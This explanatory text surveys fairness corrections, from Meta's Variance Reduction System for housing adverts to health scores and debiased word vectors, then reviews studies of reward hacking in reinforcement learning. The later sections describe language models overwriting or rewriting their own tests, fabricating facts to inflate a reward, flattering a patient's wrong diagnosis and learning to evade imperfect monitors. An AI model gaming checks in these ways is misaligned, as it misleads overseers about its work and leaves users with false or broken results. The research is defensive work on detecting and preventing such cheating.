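The same skew can occur when men and women are equally likely to click. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, the best rival advert might be worth 22 cents for a woman and 18 cents for a man. The landlord's advert, worth 20 cents for either, again reaches only men. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) demonstrated both causes on Facebook, using adverts targeted at highly inclusive audiences. The budget and the content of the advert each contributed significantly to the skew.

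Taking predicted clicks out of the ranking would therefore remove only one of the two causes, but a correction based on the audience an advert actually reaches can offset both.

### The settlement

According to the Justice Department's web page on the case, the government alleged that Meta used algorithms that relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex, to determine who received housing adverts. A court approved the settlement on 27 June 2022. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed.

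The removed tool, Special Ad Audience, delivered adverts to people who resembled a group the advertiser already had, such as its customers. Imana and colleagues say an earlier audit found persistent demographic bias in the tool, despite changes Meta had agreed to in a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups. Meta stopped using it for housing adverts and agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options that describe or relate to protected characteristics.

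Meta had already barred advertisers from targeting certain adverts by gender, age or postcode, but this did not change the auction, and the landlord in the example did not use such targeting anyway (Meta, 2023). The settlement therefore also required an offset, which Meta called the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

The VRS compares two sets of shares. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the advert impressions that Meta showed in the past 30 days to people who fit the advertiser's targeting. (An impression is one showing of an advert to one person.) The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular advert. The gap, which the settlement calls the variance, is

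variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|,

where the sum runs over the groups. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50 per cent and the advert's impressions go 40 per cent to men and 60 per cent to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 per cent. That is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to close the gap.

Meta calculates this separately for sex and for race. It uses the sex that users report and estimates race from their surnames and postcodes, though these estimates can be inaccurate. It also adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

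When the VRS finds a gap, it scales the advertiser's bid up or down for particular users. In the first example, raising the bid for women by 20 per cent makes the advert worth 19.2 cents, which beats the rival's 18, so more women see the flat. Lowering the bid for men by 15 per cent makes the advert worth 17 cents, so men stop seeing it. This also narrows the gap, but it doesn't show the flat to any more women.

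The VRS keeps measuring and adjusting while the advert runs, much as a Lagrange multiplier adjusts during training, so Meta does not need to know the size of the bias beforehand. This is an advantage over the fixed penalties on length that developers tried on language models.

### Targets that the company could meet

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that it and Meta had agreed compliance targets that would take effect in stages. Imana and colleagues list the share of housing adverts that must stay within each limit.

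| Limit on the gap | Adverts with at least 300 impressions | Adverts with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

It is reasonable to allow some misses, because results for adverts with few impressions vary by chance. If every impression were a fair coin toss between a man and a woman, an advert with 300 impressions would still show a gap above 5 per cent about 8 per cent of the time. With 1,000 impressions, this would happen about 0.2 per cent of the time.

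Guidehouse, a consulting firm, reviewed Meta's compliance and recalculated the variance for each housing advert. It had issued five reports by the end of 2024. According to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Guidehouse verified that the system met the agreed standards. But Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, and supplied the totals it worked from. Guidehouse ran no test adverts and received no information about costs.

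Imana and colleagues point out that Meta could meet these targets without giving more people access to housing adverts, because the variance is calculated from impressions, not the number of people reached. If men and women have equal eligible ratios, an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance for sex.

The targets also count every advert equally, however many people see it. To show how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political adverts with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. For race, the target allows 19 per cent of adverts to exceed the 10 per cent limit. If those were the adverts with the most impressions, they would account for 78.9 per cent of all impressions. The researchers present this only as a possibility, and have no evidence that Meta chose which adverts exceed the limit in this way.

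### An outside test with 36 pairs of adverts

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS by running each advert twice, once with the system on and once with it off. They used adverts that weren't for housing and turned the VRS on by declaring one copy of each to be about housing. Real housing adverts couldn't be run with the VRS off, because Meta requires advertisers to declare them.

The researchers ran six adverts: two for universities and one each for a hair product, golf, insurance and a financial product. They expected the hair advert to reach mostly Black women and the golf advert mostly white men. They built each audience from North Carolina's voter records, starting with 30,000 people divided equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. Three audiences per advert and separate tests for race and sex made 36 pairs.

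Meta reports the region where people saw an advert but not their race. The researchers took only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others, so that they could infer race from the region.

They also had to estimate the eligible ratios, which Meta does not publish. They used the average audience of all the adverts with the VRS on, which was 42 per cent Black and 58 per cent white, and 45 per cent male and 55 per cent female. This is partly circular, because it assumes that the VRS works. But the shares were almost the same when they checked which of the uploaded people Meta had matched to accounts. Those people were 43 per cent Black and 57 per cent white, and 45 per cent male and 55 per cent female.

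The VRS narrowed the gaps it was built to narrow. The gap for race exceeded 10 per cent in all 18 comparisons without the VRS, but with it was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. The gap for sex needed less correction, as it was already below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 comparisons.

But turning on the VRS also cut the number of people the adverts reached by 9.82 per cent and raised the cost of reaching each 1,000 people by 12.02 per cent, averaged over all 36 pairs.

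Imana and colleagues found that in four of the six pairs that used the hair advert, fewer people in both groups saw the advert with the VRS on. In a fifth, one group saw it much less, without a matching gain for the other. So in most of these pairs the gap closed because the better-served group lost exposure, with little or no gain for the other group, an effect researchers call levelling down.

The test has limits. The two copies of an advert went to different people so that the copies wouldn't bid against each other, but this means they may have faced different competition. Anything else that Meta changes when an advertiser declares a housing advert would also appear as an effect of the VRS. A $20 advert that runs for a day may not behave like a long campaign, since the VRS took a few hours to have an effect.

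Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to employment and credit adverts, for which the settlement set no targets. The researchers tested the extension with the hair advert on three audiences.

| How they declared the advert | Share of the audience that was Black |
|---|---|
| No special category | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The gap for employment and credit stayed above 10 per cent. One advert is weak evidence, but it suggests that the same system corrected much less where no legal target applied.

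### A cheaper correction

Imana and colleagues then compared the VRS with a much simpler method, splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group than a single campaign with the VRS, and so cost less per person.

With the budget split, the auction can still favour the women most likely to click over other women, but it can't spend the women's $5 on men. This is closer to removing an opportunity than to penalizing its use. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, since some groups cost more to reach, and the researchers don't present the method as a complete solution. They conclude that the higher costs come from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

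Landlords can't use this method themselves to correct biased delivery. Meta's *Special Ad Categories* bars housing advertisers from choosing a gender, because they could use the same option to exclude women. Meta could split the budget for landlords, using the race estimates it already makes for the VRS. *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that advertisers who can choose groups can split their budgets to pursue their own definition of a fair audience, while the VRS works only on Meta's platforms.

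### After June 2026

The court's oversight of Meta ended on 27 June 2026, and the settlement no longer obliges Meta to meet the targets or submit to a reviewer. It is unclear from Meta's developer documents whether the VRS is still running.

*Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026), published on 29 July, still sets out rules for a special category of housing campaigns. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a log that runs to 5 November, lists no relaxation of the housing restrictions. But those restrictions began in December 2019, before the lawsuit, so they would not necessarily end with the settlement. Neither document mentions the VRS. The VRS adjusts bids inside the auction and does not report the adjustments to advertisers, so Meta could switch it off without changing anything in an advertiser's software.

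Removing a targeting option is easier to monitor than adding an offset. An advertiser can see whether the option has come back, but would need paired tests like those of Imana and colleagues to find out whether an offset was still in place.

### What a fairness constraint can miss

The VRS is a fairness constraint, a rule that limits how differently a system may treat groups. Developers more often apply such constraints when they train a model, for instance by requiring a lender's model to approve two groups at similar rates. The rates may then match in the training data but not among new applicants.

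Suppose the model approves 36 per cent of a large group and 15 of the 50 people in a small one, or 30 per cent. To match the rates, it must approve three more people in the small group. A flexible model can do this by learning exceptions that fit three particular applicants. It then satisfies the constraint on the training data, but few new applicants will fit those exceptions, so the approval rate for new applicants from the small group stays near 30 per cent.

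*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposes splitting the data into one part that trains the model and another that determines how strongly to enforce the constraint. Because the model never trains on the second part, it can't satisfy the constraint by memorizing the people in it. In the paper's experiments, this made constraints hold better on new data. The VRS mostly avoids the problem because it measures each advert's audience while the advert is running.

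A constraint can also hold for every group it names but fail for people who belong to two of them. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that treats races and sexes equally overall but favours some combinations of the two. The delivery of an advert could be skewed in the same way. Suppose Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of the eligible audience, and the impressions are divided among them as follows.

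| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 10% | **50%** |
| White | 10% | 40% | **50%** |
| Total | **50%** | **50%** | 100% |

The variance is zero for race and zero for sex, so the advert passes both of the settlement's tests. Yet Black women see it less than half as often as they would under an even split. With two sexes and four racial categories, Meta could check all eight combinations directly, but checking gets harder as the number of characteristics grows. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, though they also give an algorithm that worked on real data.

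### Corrections that work through proxies

Developers often use data on race or sex to enforce a fairness constraint while training a model, but withhold that data when the model makes decisions, partly because US law restricts treating people differently on those grounds. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) show in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* that the model can then meet the constraint by using other features as stand-ins for race or sex.

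Their example is an employer who based past hiring decisions only on work experience, and the men in the data have more of it. Hair length is irrelevant to the job but differs between men and women. A model that must select both sexes at similar rates, without using anyone's sex as an input, learns to favour applicants with long hair.

Suppose the original rule was to hire anyone with at least ten years of experience. The constrained model might instead require 11 points, with one point for each year and two for long hair. A short-haired woman with ten years of experience would then score 10 and be rejected, while a long-haired man with nine would score 11 and be hired. The correction brings men's and women's hiring rates closer together, but it harms some of the women it was meant to help.

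Lipton and colleagues argue that if an employer wants more equal rates, using sex openly does less damage. They prove that a separate cut-off for each group gives the best accuracy for a chosen level of parity. The model still ranks people within each group by experience alone. The legal objection remains, since this treats men and women differently by design.

The VRS resembles the process that Lipton and colleagues criticize. The part that adjusts bids receives a numerical summary of the person and the latest measurement of the gap, but not anyone's race or sex. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using those characteristics directly.

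This is right for groups as a whole, but the effect could be worse for individuals, because a system that relies on a summary may be wrong about people who are unusual for their group. When the system is adjusting bids to reach more women, it might bid less for a woman whose activity on Facebook resembles that of most men. Group totals like those in the paired tests can't show whether this happens.

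### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

The estimate of who will click on a housing advert may be accurate and still produce an unfair audience. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a system whose fault was easier to remove. US health systems used a commercial risk score to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The score was meant to find the sickest patients, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

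The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same help. This was because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Unequal access to care was one likely cause of this spending gap.

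The score did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a fairness constraint on its accuracy would have detected little wrong. The bad term was the choice to predict costs, rather than an error in the prediction.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained new versions of the score on the same patients, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the score predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

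They then worked with the company that made the score, using national data on about 3.7 million patients. Under the original score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. A new index that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

The company could have kept the cost prediction and raised it for Black patients. But the right increase would have depended on the kind and severity of illness, so adding $1,801 to every Black patient's predicted cost would have been too much for some and too little for others. It would also have done nothing for a white patient whose costs were low because the nearest clinic was far away. Predicting illness instead helps all of these patients, and the designers don't need to know every reason why someone's spending is low.

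The new target is still a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded conditions as well as lower costs, which may be why some of the bias remained.

For housing adverts, the nearest equivalent would be to stop ranking them by predicted clicks. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off this kind of ranking for housing, employment and credit adverts while keeping it for others. That would remove the skew caused by the predictions. Women would still see fewer of the landlord's adverts if rival advertisers paid more to reach them, so some offset might be necessary.

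### Word vectors and the bias that remained

A correction can also remove what designers measure and leave almost everything else in place. The classic demonstration uses word vectors, which are lists of a few hundred numbers that represent words in language software. Training places words near each other if people use them in similar ways, so the vectors also pick up stereotypes, and "nurse" ends up closer to "she" than to "he".

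Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found a direction in this space that separates pairs such as "she" and "he". Call it g, with length 1. For a word that should be neutral, with vector w, they subtract the part that lies along g:

w′ = w − (w · g)g.

The corrected vector then satisfies w′ · g = 0. By this measure "nurse" is exactly neutral, and the cancellation is perfect.

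*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) shows that gender is still easy to recover after the gender direction is removed. Suppose "nurse" has the coordinates (0.6, 0.8) and "engineer" has (−0.6, −0.8), where the first coordinate is the gender direction. Setting the first to zero leaves 0.8 and −0.8 in the second. If other stereotypically female words also have positive second coordinates, a program can still tell them apart from stereotypically male words.

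Gonen and Goldberg tested this subtraction and a method from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). That method confines gender to one coordinate during training so that developers can discard it, much as ODIN later did with length. They used words that were strongly biased before either correction, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. In one test, a program sorted 1,000 of these words into two clusters without being told which way each was biased. In another, a classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time.

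| Test | Subtraction: before | Subtraction: after | Separate coordinate: before | Separate coordinate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

This is a very clear case of masking. The bias disappears along the direction that the designers measure, but "nurse" stays close to "receptionist" and "hairdresser". A classifier's success shows that the remaining information is available to any system whose training rewards using it, though it doesn't prove that a later system will use it, for example to choose between job applicants.

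### What concept erasure guarantees

Later researchers tried to remove everything that a given kind of classifier could find, and not only one direction chosen beforehand. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, remove the direction it uses, and train another on what is left. They repeat this until new linear classifiers do little better than guessing. (A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results.)

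Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replace the repetition with a single formula in *LEACE*. They prove that erasure is complete for linear prediction exactly when the average vector is the same for every group:

E[x | group 1] = E[x | group 2] = …

This is because the linear score of an average vector is the average of the individual vectors' scores, so if the groups' average vectors match, every linear score has the same average in each group. Belrose and colleagues show that no linear predictor can then achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the vector, under any standard convex loss, including the one that logistic regression uses. Among all the linear corrections that achieve this, theirs changes the vectors least on average.

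The guarantee is far stronger than a zero along one chosen direction, but it doesn't extend to nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 for one group and is −1 or 1 with equal probability for the other. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression can't use the coordinate to tell them apart. A classifier that squares the coordinate separates them perfectly.

Neural networks are nonlinear, so later layers can recover information that erasure at one layer seemed to remove. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply their method at every layer of a language model. The exact guarantee still covers only labelled groups and the data used to calculate the correction.

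Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, tried to protect vectors against nonlinear classifiers too. Their protection worked against a particular type of classifier but did not carry over to other types.

Making gender undetectable to every possible classifier would mean removing everything that correlates with it, which may include much useful information. In Meta's case it would also disable the correction, because the VRS isn't given anyone's race or sex and can raise bids for an underserved group only because the summaries of users still contain traces of both.

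## Coding tests that can be cheated: penalties, filtering and closing the loophole

Corrections to a housing advert or a health score are hard to judge because nobody knows exactly what the right outcome would have been. Programming tasks are easier to study because researchers can leave a known loophole in the program that marks the answers, train a model and count the answers that cheat. They can also close the loophole and train the same model again to see what removal would have achieved.

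### A model that could replace its own tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. A solution earned 3 points if it passed every test, and a properly formatted answer earned another 0.5. Each prompt named the function that would run the tests. This created a loophole, because the model's code could define a function with the same name, which then replaced the real one. The researchers counted an answer as a cheat if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

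Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09 per cent of its answers. When the loophole was open, the model found it within about 100 training steps in every run, and the trained models cheated 79 per cent of the time. In another 14 per cent of cases they solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Models trained with the loophole closed cheated about 0 per cent of the time.

The researchers then left the loophole open and tried two remedies, using a perfect cheat detector that they could build because they had the real tests. One remedy subtracted 3 points for each cheat, which held cheating at about 0 per cent. The other discarded the cheats, so that they had no direct effect on the model, and cheating rose to 0.9 per cent. Both remedies produced models that solved more problems than the model trained with the loophole closed, which the researchers had not expected and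 could not fully explain.

They also tested imperfect detectors, with three runs of each kind. When they flipped 10 per cent of the perfect detector's verdicts at random and penalized the flagged answers, one run learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15 per cent. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right only 80 per cent of the time during training, but no run learned to cheat when they penalized the answers it flagged. One did when they dropped those answers instead. A language model judge was right only about half the time, although it caught most of the cheats. Two of the three runs that dropped the answers it flagged learned to cheat.

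Less accurate detectors also produced models that were worse at coding. With equally accurate detectors, models trained with filtering solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with penalties. That is a noticeable difference for a model that solved about 12 per cent of the test problems before training.

### Why cheating crept back after the researchers dropped it

The perfect detector flagged only answers that replaced the tests and were also wrong. Correct answers that replaced the tests stayed in the training data and earned full marks.

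Suppose that the model solves a problem one time in five, whether or not it replaces the tests, and that its replacement tests always pass. The table gives the average score of the answers that count in training.

| Remedy | Answers that replace the tests | Answers that leave the tests alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | **3.5** | 1.1 |
| Penalty of 3 for each cheat | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cheats dropped | **3.5** | 1.1 |

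With the penalty, a wrong answer that replaces the tests scores 0.5, the same as any other wrong answer. The model gains nothing by replacing the tests, so the cancellation is exact. When the researchers filter out the cheats instead, they drop wrong answers that replaced the tests but keep other wrong answers. The remaining answers that replaced the tests are all correct, so the model learns to replace the tests more often, and it cheats whenever its solution is also wrong. The effect is weaker than with no remedy because only one in five answers that replace the tests counts, which fits the slow rise to 0.9 per cent.

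Longer training made the problem worse. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained ten models for 400 steps instead of 200. Cheating took over in four runs, even though they filtered out every cheat.

### How large the penalty has to be

Let R be the reward for passing the tests and P the penalty. The detector catches a share d of cheats and wrongly flags a share a of honest answers. An honest attempt succeeds with probability s. Leaving out the format reward, which nearly every answer earns, the average scores are

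- cheat: R − dP
- honest attempt: sR − aP.

Cheating therefore stops paying when

P > (1 − s)R / (d − a).

The necessary penalty depends on the gap between the two detection rates, d and a. If a detector flags every answer, it catches every cheat, but d equals a, so no penalty is large enough.

The next table applies this to detectors with random errors, using a penalty of 3. The scores include the 0.5 for formatting. The third column assumes an honest attempt succeeds 35 per cent of the time, roughly the rate Wong and colleagues report when cheating took hold.

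| Accuracy of the detector | Average score of a cheat | Average score of an honest attempt | Success rate above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | **1.55** | 0% |
| 90% | 0.8 | **1.25** | 20% |
| 70% | **1.4** | 0.65 | 60% |
| 50% | **2.0** | 0.05 | Never |

With the 90 per cent detector, honest attempts score higher than cheats on average, but not on the hardest problems. If the model can't solve a problem at all, an honest attempt scores at most 0.5, while a cheat averages 0.8. This is what went wrong in the run where the model learned to cheat despite the detector. By about step 100, roughly a fifth of its answers were cheats, and they were outscoring ordinary failures. *Steering RL Training* calculates that a penalty of 4 would have lowered a cheat's average score to −0.1.

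A larger penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. With a penalty of 3, a correct answer that the detector flags by mistake scores 0.5, no better than a wrong answer. With a penalty of 4, it scores −0.5, which is worse than a wrong answer that the detector does not flag.

Random false alarms average out over many answers, but they slow learning. Suppose a fifth of the answers are correct and none are cheats. Correct answers then score 2.5 standard deviations above wrong ones. If the detector flags 10 per cent of answers at random and the penalty is 3, the gap shrinks to 2.0 standard deviations. At 30 per cent, it shrinks to 1.6. Because the training algorithm, GRPO, measures scores in standard deviations, the signal favouring correct solutions is then about a third weaker.

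The condition also helps explain the results with real detectors. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on other kinds of deception and tried three thresholds for flagging an answer. They measured the probe's detection rates before the model began training. The last column gives the smallest penalty that would make honesty earn more reward than cheating at a success rate of 35 per cent.

| Threshold | Cheats caught | False alarms | Penalty needed |
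|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 13% | 0.8% | 16.0 |
| Standard | 51% | 9.6% | 4.7 |
| Lenient | 88% | 39.7% | 4.0 |

At the standard threshold with a penalty of 3, most runs still learned to cheat. Light penalties and strict thresholds did not prevent this. Heavier penalties and more lenient thresholds helped. But when the researchers doubled the penalty and scaled it to the probe's score, 40 per cent of runs ended with models that gave only wrong answers. The average penalty was almost as large as the reward for a correct solution, so avoiding the penalty counted for almost as much as solving the problem.

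Training against a detector with systematic errors can also teach a model to evade it. This may be why the real detectors did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy.

### Easier problems

Since the necessary penalty falls as s rises, designers can also reduce the incentive to cheat by choosing problems that the model can solve. Wong and colleagues compared a set of problems on which the model started at 20 per cent with an easier set on which it started at 49 per cent. Without any detector, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard set and in 60 per cent of runs on the easy set. Training for twice as long on the easy set made little difference.

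Without a penalty, cheating still earns more reward than trying to solve the problem, so the incentive can't explain this result. The explanation is probably how GRPO compares answers. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 cheats and the other 15 fail. The cheating answer's reward is 3.75 standard deviations above the group's average. If seven of the others solve the problem, its reward is only 0.97 standard deviations above the average, so training reinforces it far less.

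Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a similar pattern in two other small models that could rewrite their tests. The models first wrote replacement tests that their own solutions failed. They then tried to solve the problems instead, but correct solutions were rare, and they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count in each training step, the models returned to cheating sooner. On easier problems, one of the two never returned to cheating.

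### Fewer than two hundred bad examples

A model may also already tend to cheat when it reaches this stage. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine a few numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can solve the puzzle, or it can cheat by rewriting the test or changing the target to a number it can reach.

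The researchers first trained models to imitate about 15,600 answers from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only answers that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2 per cent of these answers, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for passing the test. Two of the eight models learned to cheat without the imitation stage, and some of the others did so when it was included. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not cheated before, cheated on 96 per cent of puzzles by the end, almost always by rewriting the test. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

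Khalifa and colleagues then tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. One was a flat penalty p for cheating, set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A correct solution earned 1, a cheat earned 1 − p and a failure earned 0, so a cheat always earned less than a correct solution but more than a failure.

If the model has to choose between solving and cheating in advance, an honest attempt pays better when its chance of success is above 1 − p. For the three penalties, that means 75, 50 and 25 per cent. But the model can also try to solve the puzzle first and cheat if it fails, which on average earns

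s + (1 − s)(1 − p).

This is more than s for any penalty below 1, unless the model solves every puzzle. One published answer follows this course: the model tries combinations of numbers, finds none that reaches the target and rewrites the test. The penalty therefore makes an honest answer score higher than cheating only on puzzles the model can solve, and cheating still scores higher on the rest.

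All three penalties nevertheless cut cheating to below 20 per cent, and the larger ones worked better. The share of puzzles the model solved without cheating kept rising during training. The penalties also reduced cheating on other programming tasks. On one standard set, the rate of cheating among answers that passed the visible tests fell from 38 to 15 per cent as the penalty increased.

Filtering worked even better. The researchers removed the cheating answers before the imitation stage, then ran the same reinforcement learning without a penalty. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy.

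Filtering removed the habit of cheating but not the incentive, since a cheat would still have earned the full reward. Filtering may not always be enough, because two of the eight models found the loophole without any examples.

To filter the examples, Khalifa and colleagues had to check each one against the original puzzle only once, whereas a penalty needs a detector throughout training. In this task the detector can be very simple, because every cheat changes the puzzle or the test, and comparing them with the original files reveals the change.

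### How normalization can undo a penalty

GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, so the flat penalty cancels out completely in a group that contains only cheats and failures. The table shows two groups of eight answers.

| Group | Answer | Normalized score, no penalty | Normalized score, p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cheats, four failures | Cheat | +0.94 | **+0.94** |
| | Failure | −0.94 | −0.94 |
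| One solution, three cheats, four failures | Solution | +0.94 | +2.30 |
| | Cheat | +0.94 | **+0.09** |
| | Failure | −0.94 | −0.65 |

In the first group, the penalty cuts the reward for a cheat from 1 to 0.25. It also shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so dividing by the standard deviation restores the cheat's full advantage. If the group contains even one correct solution, the push towards cheating nearly disappears. Qwen2.5-7B could learn to solve most of the puzzles, which probably explains why the flat penalties worked as well as they did.

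*Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cancellation for a bonus. If every correct answer in a group receives the same bonus and wrong answers earn nothing, the division removes the bonus.

If every answer in the group is a cheat and incurs the same penalty, normalization cancels the penalty completely. Each answer's reward then equals the group average, so its score is zero whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. The model may therefore learn nothing from a penalty introduced after it has begun to cheat every time.

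Wu and Tang recommend applying a penalty before normalization, so that the group's average and spread reflect it. They score each answer by how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity on sentences about taking illegitimate shortcuts. In one version of their method, they subtract a multiple of this score from the reward if it is above the group's average. In another, they multiply the reward by

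1 − α × (a number between 0.5 and 1),

where the number rises with the shortcut score and α sets the strength.

The strength, α, matters for the same reason as the size of p. A successful cheat gets a reward of 3.5, and an incorrect program that runs gets 0.5. If the cheat's shortcut score is one standard deviation above average, α = 1 lowers its reward to about 0.9, which is still more than the incorrect program gets. α = 2 lowers it to about −1.6. In Wu and Tang's experiments with the model Phi-4-mini, raising α from 1 to 2 cut cheating from 84 to 25 per cent. With the version that subtracts, the same cheat would still get 1.5 at α = 2, and cheating remained at 65 per cent.

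Designers also can't always make up for rare detection with a larger penalty. If they can check only one cheat in ten, the condition for P requires a penalty about ten times as large, but *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that normalization caps the penalty's effect. In a group of eight with one detected cheat, that answer's normalized score can't fall below −2.47, while each of the other seven receives nearly +0.35, including any unchecked cheats.

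In an example with four cheats and four failures, the expected push towards cheating was +0.468 without checks and −0.468 when the researchers checked every answer. With occasional checks and enlarged penalties, it was +0.016, so training still slightly favoured cheating. The paper's remedy is to calculate how the checks change a whole group's normalized scores and enlarge that change instead of the penalties.

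### Penalties compared with a closed loophole

Wu and Tang also trained their models without write access to the tests, which closed the loophole. After training, they restored access to measure cheating but not to measure programming ability.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
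| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Best penalty based on the shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Loophole closed | **2.5%** | **15.2%** | **1.9%** | **6.8%** |

The penalties recovered much of the lost ability, but closing the loophole was better on every measure. Wu and Tang accept that restricting a model's permissions is generally simpler than their method. They left the tests exposed because they wanted to study how cheating develops.

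Wong and colleagues made a similar comparison on a task where locking a file can't close the loophole. Their model wrote short biographies of famous people and earned points for detail, correctness and quality. Detail depended on the number of factual claims, and correctness on the share of claims that a Wikipedia article supported. When the researchers created a loophole by counting detail twice, the model learned to invent facts.

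| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Detail counted twice, no penalty | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Detail counted twice, basic judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Detail counted twice, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | **0.55** |
| Detail counted once | 0.37 | **0.49** | 0.54 |

The improved set-up used a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and some easier subjects. It stopped almost all fabrication, measured as biographies with many claims and few true ones. Yet correctness rose only from 0.23 to 0.32, while it reached 0.49 when the researchers corrected the weight.

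On a third task, a medical chatbot earned half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. An improved judge reduced this behaviour to the level of a model trained without the half marks, with no loss of accuracy. Offsetting an unwanted term can therefore work as well as removing it, but Wong and colleagues conclude that better monitoring is no substitute for careful design of the training environment.

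Removing the unwanted reward also requires blocking every way to collect it. In the arithmetic puzzle, making only the test file read-only would have stopped Qwen2.5-7B from cheating but not Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without examples and always did so by changing the puzzle. A model that can't use one route may find the other, as the nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts. Marking each answer against a protected copy of the original puzzle would close both routes.

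Closing the loophole after training doesn't stop the models from cheating. Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on ordinary programming problems, where the models cheated by writing the expected outputs of the visible tests into their programs. Among Qwen2.5-7B's answers that passed those tests, the share that cheated had risen from 3 to 38 per cent, even though the model had learned a different way to cheat in training.

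### Training the cheating into parameters that can be deleted

Ward and colleagues, whose toy experiments showed that penalties left undetected behaviour in place, propose another use for an imperfect detector. Their method, GRAFT, is a form of gradient routing, a way to control which parameters learn from which examples. They add two sets of new neurons to a model. When the detector flags an answer, only one set, the "forget" set, learns from it. Both sets learn from all other answers. After training, they delete the forget set.

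In the main version of the method, the detector never changes the reward, so an answer gets no extra reward for evading detection. Cheating becomes common during training, and the method depends on the tendency to cheat becoming concentrated in the neurons that the researchers will delete.

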